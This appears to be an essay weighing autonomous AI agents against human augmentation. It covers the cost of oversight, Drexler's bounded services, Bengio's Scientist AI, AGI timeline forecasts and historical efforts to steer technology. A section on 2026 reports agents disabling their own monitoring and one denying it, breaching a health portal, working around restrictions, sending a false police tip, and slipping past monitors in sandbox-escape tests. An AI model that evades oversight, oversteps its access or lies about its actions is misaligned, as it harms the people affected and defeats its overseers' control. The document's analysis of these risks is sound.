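If a machine takes ten seconds per step and a person takes a minute to check it, making the machine ten times faster cuts the total only from 70 seconds to 61. Without the check, the same improvement cuts each step from ten seconds to one. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour also adds $1 per check, which is probably far more than ten seconds of computing costs. Approving steps in batches recovers much of the lost speed, but a reviewer who spends five minutes on 20 steps has only 15 seconds for each.

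Supervision also limits how much work a company can do at once. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares giving a cleaner a better vacuum cleaner with building a robot that cleans by itself. The vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Branwen adds that the US Air Force found it hard to recruit enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that their workload seemed to be leading the pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny.

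Augmenting the supervisor would help, but probably not enough. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare augmented humans to cyborg horses competing with cars. They give the horse builders a head start of up to twenty years over the first mass-market car and still expect the car to win. They write that even if an implant let someone control ten computers by thought, an AI system might control a million and work ten thousand times faster. In the example above, a reviewer who thought twice as fast would cut each step from 70 seconds to 40, but removing that reviewer would still make the task four times faster. The comparison is persuasive for competition without rules, but less so if there are rules, because people can decide which AI systems to allow, while horses had no say in whether people bought cars.

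### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its actions can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemical becomes toxic at some dose between 0 and 100 milligrams, and a researcher wants to find that dose to within 1 milligram. Testing random doses would take roughly 100 tests or more. Starting at 50 and halving the remaining range after each result takes seven. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to a professional's level. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it try positions that never came up in those games.

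But the toxicity example only requires the system to choose the tests. A person can still approve and run them, and seven approvals take little effort. Autonomy matters far more when learning takes millions of attempts, as it did in Go, where nobody could approve every move. Even then, the attempts affected nothing outside the game, so developers can sometimes let a system learn from its own actions without letting it act in the world.

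Training may produce agents even if developers don't want them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI systems behave more like agents as developers train them to solve harder problems. OpenAI's o1, for example, broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A planning tool might even recommend turning itself into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when people ask an AI for the best plan within their resources, the AI is itself an unusually useful resource. The best plan may therefore be to put the AI in charge, in which case a perfectly honest adviser would recommend it.

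### Mechanize and Drago on inevitability

In their essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and makes training environments for AI agents, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil call the decision between agents and augmentation a "false choice". They infer that technologies arrive soon after the earlier ones they depend on, whatever anyone decides, because inventors often make the same discovery independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. A society can do without nuclear power because it has other sources of energy, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so countries keep building them. Barnett and colleagues think full automation is like nuclear weapons in this respect, since a country that refused it would quickly fall behind.

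In *Technocalvinism*, an October 2025 reply, Luke Drago compares the claim that Mechanize's goal is inevitable to the doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Even very useful inventions don't always spread. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if its goal is inevitable.

He argues that automation creates customers for augmentation tools, because people whose jobs are at risk will pay for tools that keep them competitive. These people far outnumber the companies buying automation and give faster feedback, so augmentation tools might improve quickly, much as solar panels became cheaper when manufacturers made more of them. He recommends AI systems loyal to a single user, models that people can run on their own hardware, and very powerful tools for narrow problems. He concedes that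 augmentation may not stay competitive on every task, and warns that if too many people lose their jobs first, they won't be able to pay for the tools.

Drago is right that simultaneous discovery doesn't prove that the order of technologies is fixed. But his argument relied partly on agents performing poorly in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. His main proposal also relies on agents. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI systems for individual users, and he imagines billions of these systems completing tasks and trading information on people's behalf. They would work for individuals and might spread income more widely, but a person wouldn't be in charge of each action.

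Mechanize's argument is also less damaging to augmentation than it seems. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology, and the plan to halt AI and enhance people needs only a delay, although it may have to last decades. People also do not become unnecessary as soon as machines do most of the work. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that AI will soon write most code, but that most software jobs will not disappear immediately. Compilers, which translate programs into machine code, already write nearly all of that code, and programmers still have jobs.

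### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that the most useful AI would be a single general agent. He proposes a large collection of services, each with a limited task, including services that develop new services. To design a spacecraft, several AI systems would draft competing plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out its parts within fixed budgets, and monitors would report problems. Drexler thinks such a collection could do anything a general agent could and would be easier to test, because engineers could examine each part separately.

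He accepts that speed will push people out of tactical decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile. But in strategic decisions quality matters more than speed, and a government can take years to revise its strategy. An AI system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer leaders excellent options, and they would lose little by taking time to choose. The earlier example supports him if people approve whole plans instead of individual steps. A thousand steps of 10 seconds each take about 2.8 hours, so spending an hour on the plan makes the whole task only 36 per cent longer.

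In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that AI has since developed in this direction, and that most "agentic" products organise limited tasks instead of pursuing goals of their own. But he admitted in 2019 that there is no clear line between services and agents. Someone could give the coordinating service an open-ended goal, such as making as much money as possible, and skip the step where people choose the plan. Services that develop other services could also build a general agent, and Drexler thinks somebody will probably use them to do so unless others prevent it.

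Turning a tool into an agent has also become easier since 2019. Developers now mostly train one general model and then instruct it to do particular jobs. A model working as a narrow service can often do much more, so its limits come from its instructions and access rather than its abilities.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of an AI system only if it had intelligence, goals and the means to act. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no means to act beyond answering questions. Its world model would propose theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. Its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If two theories of a disease were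 equally probable, and a drug had a 90 per cent chance of working under one and 30 per cent under the other, the system should report 60 per cent.

Language models first learn by imitating what people write, and may pick up human motives that way. Scientist AI would instead treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as evidence that somebody said so, then judge separately whether it was true. Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its answers, so it would have no incentive to, say, change an election's result through its forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper by Bengio's team, argues mathematically that under certain assumptions this training is extremely unlikely to produce a system with hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate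 misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues explain that it would be simple to turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next question. They would have another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and block any whose chance of causing harm was above a threshold. This protects people only if whoever runs the system leaves the check in place and sets a very strict threshold. If the threshold allowed actions with a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, an agent that took 10,000 such actions would have about a 63 per cent chance of causing serious harm at least once, assuming the risks were independent.

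LawZero is now researching agents itself. Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that Bengio believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. That might make agents much safer, but it would not keep people making the decisions. Critics also fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late, because the leading models are improving fast and are expensive to match.

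### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre's rule against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence would allow a self-driving car, which does only one job, and a general chatbot that has little autonomy because it waits for approval. But the missing property may be easy to add. The best models are already general and highly capable, so the rule would mainly limit their autonomy, which a user could restore with a short program that approves every request. Someone could also add generality by connecting several narrow tools to a general planner.

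Aguirre therefore doesn't rely on software alone. He also proposes capping the computing power used to run AI, partly to stop systems from operating too quickly. Slowing them would reduce the economic reason for removing people. If the cap made the machine take 60 seconds over each step, skipping a 60-second human review would only double the speed.

### What agents did in 2026

Agents can now finish long tasks, though not reliably. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models could complete tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours about half the time. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months. FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison Anthropic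 published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Revenue from agents is harder to estimate. The Fortune article *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, but that figure includes chatbot subscriptions.

The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled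 to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which should worry any company that hopes to replace human reviewers with AI.

Other researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers. These results fit Drexler's division of labour, in which people choose the aims and judge the plans. But agents need much less supervision if software can check their work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that agents are well suited to rebuilding the source code of video games, because a program can compare the result with the original.

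The incidents disclosed in October show what can go wrong when nobody approves each step. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the middle of the month. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* describes two other cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

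Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

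We can't tell from a count of incidents how often agents misbehave, because nobody outside the companies knows how many tasks went well. But the incidents weaken Drexler's case, since agents overstepped their limits while doing fairly ordinary jobs. They also make monitoring more important just as it is getting harder. In December the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, slipped past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The incidents have not stopped the development of agents, since OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in November.

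### Reliability and liability

Mistakes give companies a reason to keep human reviewers, but the reason becomes weaker as agents improve. Let e be the chance of a serious mistake in each step, c the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches, L what a mistake costs the company, and w the cost of the review. Reviewing a step is worthwhile if

e × c × L > w

Suppose reviewing one step of an agent's work costs $1 and catches half of mistakes. If the agent makes one mistake in 100 steps, review is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $200. If it makes one in 10,000, a mistake has to cost more than $20,000. Unreliability will therefore keep people reviewing agents' work only for a while, and at the pace of improvement METR measured, that may not be long for routine software work.

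Liability can keep reviewers in place longer by raising L, the company's loss from a mistake. Suppose a mistake does $100,000 of damage, but the company usually pays only a tenth because victims have to prove negligence. L is then $10,000, and the company would stop reviewing the more reliable agent. Under the strict liability that Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, L would be the full $100,000, and each $1 review would save the company $5 on average.

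Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the economic pressure would remain. Liability has less effect on the largest risks, because no company can pay for damage greater than its assets. It also gives companies a reason to check their agents' work, but not to use people to do it. If an AI monitor caught 80 per cent of mistakes for one cent, a liable company would choose it over a person who caught half of them for a dollar. To keep people in charge in that case, governments would have to require a human decision and ensure that the person had enough time to make it properly.

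## Can augmentation arrive in time to matter?

Decision support is already in use, but strong amplification doesn't exist yet, and enhanced children would need years to grow up. Whether they could help depends on when AGI arrives. Many forecasts from late 2026 put AGI within a few years, while even a well-funded genetic programme would probably need more than 20 years.

### When AGI might arrive

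METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that AI completes in about half of attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon had reached up to 27 hours by November and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold each year, reaching about seven working weeks in late 2027 and a full working year around October 2028.

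*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but at the present pace that would shift any projected date by only about four months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours. Current models are well past 30 minutes, so this does little to explain their recent progress.

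Forecasters disagree partly because they define AGI differently. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, gives "Minimal AGI" a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Hassabis expects human-level ability across a broad range of thinking within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought earlier this year that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, has a median of 2040 for full automation, but even he gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert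 before 2029, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

### The case for longer timelines

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), TsviBT argued that AGI was not very likely to come very soon, and that people should also prepare for worlds where it takes 20 or 50 years. TsviBT still doubts that anyone can be 80 per cent confident of AGI within 15 years. Models do well where there are many human examples to copy, which could explain their rapid progress even if they are poor at forming new concepts or learning from a few examples. AI also speeds up coding, but TsviBT thinks coding is not what holds back the most important research. The philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin in July that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself probably won't cause an explosion in ability.

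Events since then have weakened these arguments. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures that had no human proofs to copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

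The assessment changed the minds of the AI 2027 forecasters. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large acceleration by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI will probably outperform the best teams of human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

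The best recent evidence on the other side is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that by September AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Naam puts that at 133 times the real figure at OpenAI and 177 times the real figure at Google, which implies real figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. If the length of task AI can complete in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, even Google's figure would reach 26.7 hours in a little over two years. The rate of growth therefore matters more than the current gap, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is a serious objection, but the growth data cover only four months at one company, and Anthropic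 may be ahead.

The track record of AI forecasts is a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast slipped by the same factor of up to three, AGI would arrive in at most nine years, when a child conceived today would be eight.

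### How long augmentation would take

TsviBT guesses that strong reprogenetics could be technically ready in 5 to 10 years if somebody spent roughly $200 million to $1 billion on it. Clinics would then have to show that the method was safe, and enough parents would have to choose it. The table adds 15 years (the low end of TsviBT's range) to 25 years (the high end of Riccardo Zucco's) for the children to grow up, and a decade or two for research. The table's figures for testing and uptake are invented.

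| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the method | 5 years | 10 years |
| Safety tests and approval | 2 years | 10 years |
| Waiting for enough parents to use it | 1 year | 10 years |
| Growing up | 15 years | 25 years |
| **Augmented people at work** | **Year 23** | **Year 55** |
| Finding a solution | 10 years | 20 years |
| **Solution ready** | **Year 33** | **Year 75** |

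The two years of testing in the fast case would not show whether the first monkeys grew up healthy, because a macaque takes about four years to mature. One reader of TsviBT's posts guessed that useful gains were about 50 years away, because a lightly modified generation might have to reach adulthood without serious problems before anyone attempted larger changes.

TsviBT doubts that a method for adults would be any faster without an enormous investment. Nobody knows which intervention would work, so researchers would need many rounds of trials on volunteers, and each round could take years. People also get better at intelligence tests with practice, which can look like a real gain. Someone whose brain had improved might need years to develop new ways of thinking. Ten two-year rounds would take as long as raising a child.

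Running many experiments at once would help, but TsviBT sees too little commercial demand to pay for it. Demand is stronger for implants, which have a medical market and now attract hundreds of millions of dollars. AI might also shorten each round of experiments by designing better electrodes or drugs, but it can't shorten the time children take to grow up, which limits reprogenetics. So if AI greatly speeds up biology before becoming dangerous, methods for augmenting adults could overtake reprogenetics.

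### What an earlier solution is worth

A simple model shows how much it would help to finish sooner. Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, as long as it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. Suppose also that AGI is a disaster if it comes before augmented people have found a solution, and that the danger ends once they have. Bringing the solution forward from year 50 to year 40 then averts

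(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

of the risk, which is simply the chance that AGI would have arrived between those two dates.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median arrival | Chance of no AGI by year 23 | Risk averted, year 50 to 40 | Risk averted, year 20 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 31% | 5.2 points | 10.5 points |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 9% | 1.0 point | 8.4 points |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 0.6% | 0.01 points | 2.4 points |

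The top row roughly matches Erdil's median of 2040. On that timeline, enhanced people have a fair chance in the fast case of being at work before AGI arrives. The bottom row is close to Hassabis's forecast, under which they have almost no chance, and only a method much quicker than reprogenetics would make a noticeable difference.

TsviBT's *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) uses a fuller version of the model, which allows for not knowing how long the work will take. If the plan could start in either year s₁ or the later year s₂, the benefit of the earlier start is

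Σ P(the work takes t years) × P(AGI arrives between years t + s₁ and t + s₂)

where the sum runs over every possible t. In TsviBT's example, augmented people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the method exists, and then need ten stages of research averaging two years each. With a 5 per cent yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 averts 2.3 points of risk, and having it in 10 instead of 20 averts 3.2. With a 20 per cent yearly chance, the first of those gains falls to less than 0.01 points. TsviBT described 5 per cent as "pretty aggressive" in 2022, but it now corresponds to one of the more cautious forecasts.

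These figures have to come down because augmentation might fail and AGI might turn out well anyway. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If augmented people would have a 30 per cent chance of finding a solution, the 5.2 points fall to about 0.8 and the 1.0 to about 0.14. Even 0.14 points equals saving about 11 million people out of eight billion, which is why advocates still think the work worthwhile. At a 20 per cent yearly chance, the benefit of the slow route practically disappears.

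The model also uses a constant yearly chance of AGI, but many people expect AGI either soon or, if present methods stall, much later. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI in the next ten years and a 2 per cent chance in each year after that. Moving the solution from year 50 to year 40 then averts 2.0 points. With a constant yearly chance that also gave 80 per cent in the first decade, the same change would avert only 0.13 points, because AGI would almost certainly have arrived by year 40. Moving a faster method from year 20 to year 15 averts 4.9 points with the constant chance but only 1.7 with the changing one, because AGI is then less likely to arrive in those five years.

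So slow augmentation still has some value even if we are fairly confident that AGI will arrive within a decade. But augmentation that arrives after year 10 can avert at most the 20 points of risk that remain, and it would avert none if AGI were certain to come within the decade.

### A year of pause for a year of augmentation

Suppose governments pause AI completely for p years while work on augmentation continues. If the solution is ready in year T, AI development continues for only T − p years before then, so the chance that the solution arrives before AGI is (1 − h)ᵀ⁻ᵖ. Lengthening the pause by a year and finishing augmentation a year sooner both reduce T − p by one, which is why TsviBT counts them as equally valuable.

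They also make each other more valuable. The table shows the effect of bringing the solution forward from year 40 to year 35, assuming a 10 per cent yearly chance of AGI.

| Length of pause | Chance of safety, solution in year 40 | Chance of safety, solution in year 35 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 2.5% | 1.0 point |
| 10 years | 4.2% | 7.2% | 2.9 points |
| 20 years | 12.2% | 20.6% | 8.4 points |
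| 30 years | 34.9% | 59.0% | 24.2 points |

Five years of faster augmentation hardly help without a pause, but a 30-year pause makes the gain 24 times as large, because the world is far more likely to last long enough to use the solution. If AGI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, the pause matters even more, raising the gain from 0.03 points to 22. Someone who expects AGI in about three years should therefore see a pause as almost a precondition for slow augmentation to help.

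Some AI development would probably continue during a real pause. If the pause cut the yearly risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, rather than to zero, each year of it would help about as much as speeding up augmentation by four fifths of a year. With the solution ready in year 40, a 30-year pause of this kind would give a 19 per cent chance of safety, compared with 35 per cent for a complete pause.

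A pause would give alignment researchers and diplomats more time, but it also has possible drawbacks that the model leaves out. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence reduces total risk only if AI is dangerous enough compared with threats such as pandemics, which superintelligence might help to prevent. Computing power could also build up during the pause, causing AI to advance abruptly when it ended. Faster augmentation has neither drawback and would shorten the pause governments must maintain, but the time it can save is limited. Money can speed up development and testing, but a genetic programme would still have to wait at least 15 years for the first children to grow up.

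## Has anyone changed the order of technologies before?

Plans to put augmentation first assume that people can change the timing of new technologies. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a "technological completion conjecture" that seems to make such plans pointless. It holds that unless research and development effectively stop, humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom reasons that if funders neglect one line of research, progress elsewhere will eventually make it so easy that a small effort completes it. The conjecture would be false if some capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people could develop it but never did.

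But the conjecture is about whether a capability arrives, not when, and Bostrom accepts that funding can bring one forward. A capability can also take a very long time to arrive. Charles Babbage was designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and Sandberg notes that engineers finished most of one only in 1991, although workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. A delay that long is consistent with the conjecture and much longer than the halt Yudkowsky and Soares's plan would need.

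Sandberg thinks the order of many technologies is largely accidental, because they develop slowly and independently. For example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and the opposite order might have spared the Americas epidemics. An accidental order could have been different, but that doesn't prove anyone can choose it. Deliberate attempts to change the order are better evidence. For each attempt, it helps to ask whether people chose the target in advance, what means they used, how much the timing changed, and whether there was a profitable substitute.

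| Case | Target chosen in advance? | Means | Change in timing | Substitute that paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Yes, at first to replace oil | Money | Years or decades, by rough estimates | Yes, after about 40 years |
| Batteries | Only in part | Consumer demand, then subsidies | Unknown | Yes |
| Cleaner cars | Yes | Fuel prices and norms | More than ten years, in a simulation | Yes |
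| Pneumococcal vaccine | Yes | A promise to buy | Almost five years in supply, little in invention | Only with a subsidy |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes | Law, with some money | Rich countries stopped nine years after the treaty | Yes, once the law created a market |
| Gene splicing | Yes | Norms, then funding rules | Months for most work, years for some | Safer methods of doing the same work |
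| Editing embryos | Yes | Norms and law | Probably several years so far | Yes, for most couples |
| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | A treaty | No delay | No |
| Personal computing | In part | Money | Unknown | Yes |

### Solar power and batteries

In the 1970s the US government bought solar panels in blocks, demanding lower prices and better performance each time. *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago* (Science|Business, 2024) reports that the cost of a panel fell by a factor of five between 1974 and 1981. The Reagan administration then cut the solar budget by 90 per cent in three years and ended the purchases in 1985. By then, according to the energy researcher Gregory Nemet, the modern panel had basically been invented. In Europe, a Commission official named Wolfgang Palz asked for roughly a billion ECUs (the forerunner of the euro) for factories and subsidies, but the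 Commission spent only tens of millions a year on research.

Other countries later provided the demand. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, credits Japan with a ten-year subsidy that fell to zero on a schedule, so manufacturers knew what to expect. Germany copied much of it in the 2000s, and Chinese companies then built enormous factories.

Buying more solar panels in the 1980s could have brought a tenfold fall in their price roughly nine years sooner. The price falls by about 20 per cent each time total production doubles, so a tenfold fall takes about 10.3 doublings. The world's solar capacity grew a hundredfold from 1981 to 2001, doubling every three years, and 600-fold over the next two decades, doubling every 2.2 years. A tenfold fall in price takes 31 years at the slower pace and about 22 at the faster one. This estimate assumes that production caused the whole fall in price, but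 some of it came from research. MIT's *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* (2018) attributes about 60 per cent of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market and 30 per cent to public research, which mattered most in the early years.

By 2025 solar electricity cost 89 per cent less than in 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. The price of battery packs fell even further, by 93 per cent, from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, according to McKerracher. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries for portable electronics in 1991, and buyers of camcorders, phones and laptops paid for years of improvement before electric cars needed them. Nobody planned that early development as a way to replace petrol. Medical patients could fund early improvements to brain implants in the same way.

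Solar power is the best example of a substitute that people deliberately made cheap, but it is less encouraging for AI. Fossil fuels had a two-century lead, and the world's coal use still reached a record in 2024. Solar could still help despite arriving late because the damage from fossil fuels builds up gradually, whereas a cheap substitute for AGI might be useless if it arrived after AGI.

Learning from production also works better for some kinds of augmentation than others. Manufacturers can test a batch of implants and improve the next one within months, but nobody can measure the adult intelligence of a genetically enhanced child for nearly 20 years. AI developers already benefit from mass production, because they buy chips in huge numbers and learn from their users every day.

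### Fuel prices and car patents

Governments can also steer invention by making the dangerous option more expensive. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied the patents of 3,412 firms and individuals in the car industry, classing those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for combustion engines as "dirty". Fuel taxes change at different times in different countries, and a company that sells mostly in Japan is affected more by Japanese fuel prices than one that sells mostly in America. So the researchers could compare companies that faced different fuel prices in the same year.

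A 10 per cent higher fuel price went with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. For a price rise of 40 per cent, the same estimates give

clean: 1.4^0.97 ≈ 1.39, dirty: 1.4^−0.565 ≈ 0.83

so the ratio of clean to dirty patents rises by about two thirds. In 2005 companies filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones, so a rise of that size would have made the yearly numbers roughly equal.

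Catching up in accumulated knowledge takes longer, because companies tend to keep inventing in the fields where they and their neighbours have invented before. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed at their 2005 level, but in 2020 if prices immediately rose by 40 per cent. They offer this as a rough exploration, not a forecast. Past invention slows the shift to clean technology at first and later speeds it up, which is a reason to act early.

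Norms can have a similar effect. In a later study of 8,562 firms, Aghion and other co-authors found that companies were more likely to produce clean inventions where customers cared more about the environment, especially if competition was strong. A realistic rise in both environmental concern and competition could encourage clean invention as much as a large increase in fuel prices.

The obvious equivalent for AI would be a tax on the computing power that autonomous agents use. It would redirect invention towards augmentation only if customers saw augmentation as an alternative to agents. An electric car and a petrol car both get someone to work, but a company that wants to cut its wage bill doesn't get the same thing from an agent and from a tool that makes its staff better at their jobs. The tax might be better at shifting invention from agents to AI advisers than from agents to implants.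 But the same model can serve as adviser or agent, so the tax would have to depend on how customers used it.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets certain standards once someone can supply it. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies had to cap their price at $3.50 a dose and commit to supplying vaccines for ten years. Each company's share of the money depended on how much of the expected yearly need of 200 million doses it agreed to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year would get 15 per cent, or $225 million.

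Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which the same organisation bought for poor countries without such a promise. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison is only suggestive, because the vaccines differ in other ways and the three economists had helped to design the scheme.

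The money had very little effect on research and development, according to an independent evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*. Two suitable vaccines were already in advanced stages of development when donors chose the target, and companies with earlier-stage candidates didn't get them ready any sooner. The commitment encouraged companies to build factories for vaccines they already knew how to make.

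Strong amplification is at a much earlier stage, so this case gives little evidence that a promise to buy it would work. Kremer and colleagues think commitments to buy products that are far from ready could bring larger benefits, but they expect politicians to prefer products that are close to ready. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby, and ministers get little credit for a success that comes after they leave office. This problem would be extreme for reprogenetics.

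### Replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. DuPont, the largest producer, looked for substitutes during the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont resumed its research in 1986, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs. They agreed to larger cuts as substitutes became available. Rich countries stopped producing CFCs for almost all uses by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010, with help from a fund for their costs.

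The history of CFCs suggests that a credible threat of restraint can help to create substitutes, which complicates Barnett and colleagues' argument that people can restrain only technologies with good substitutes. DuPont stopped looking for alternatives to CFCs when it expected no regulation and started again when it expected some. If governments seriously threatened to cap autonomous AI, investors might likewise put more money into augmentation.

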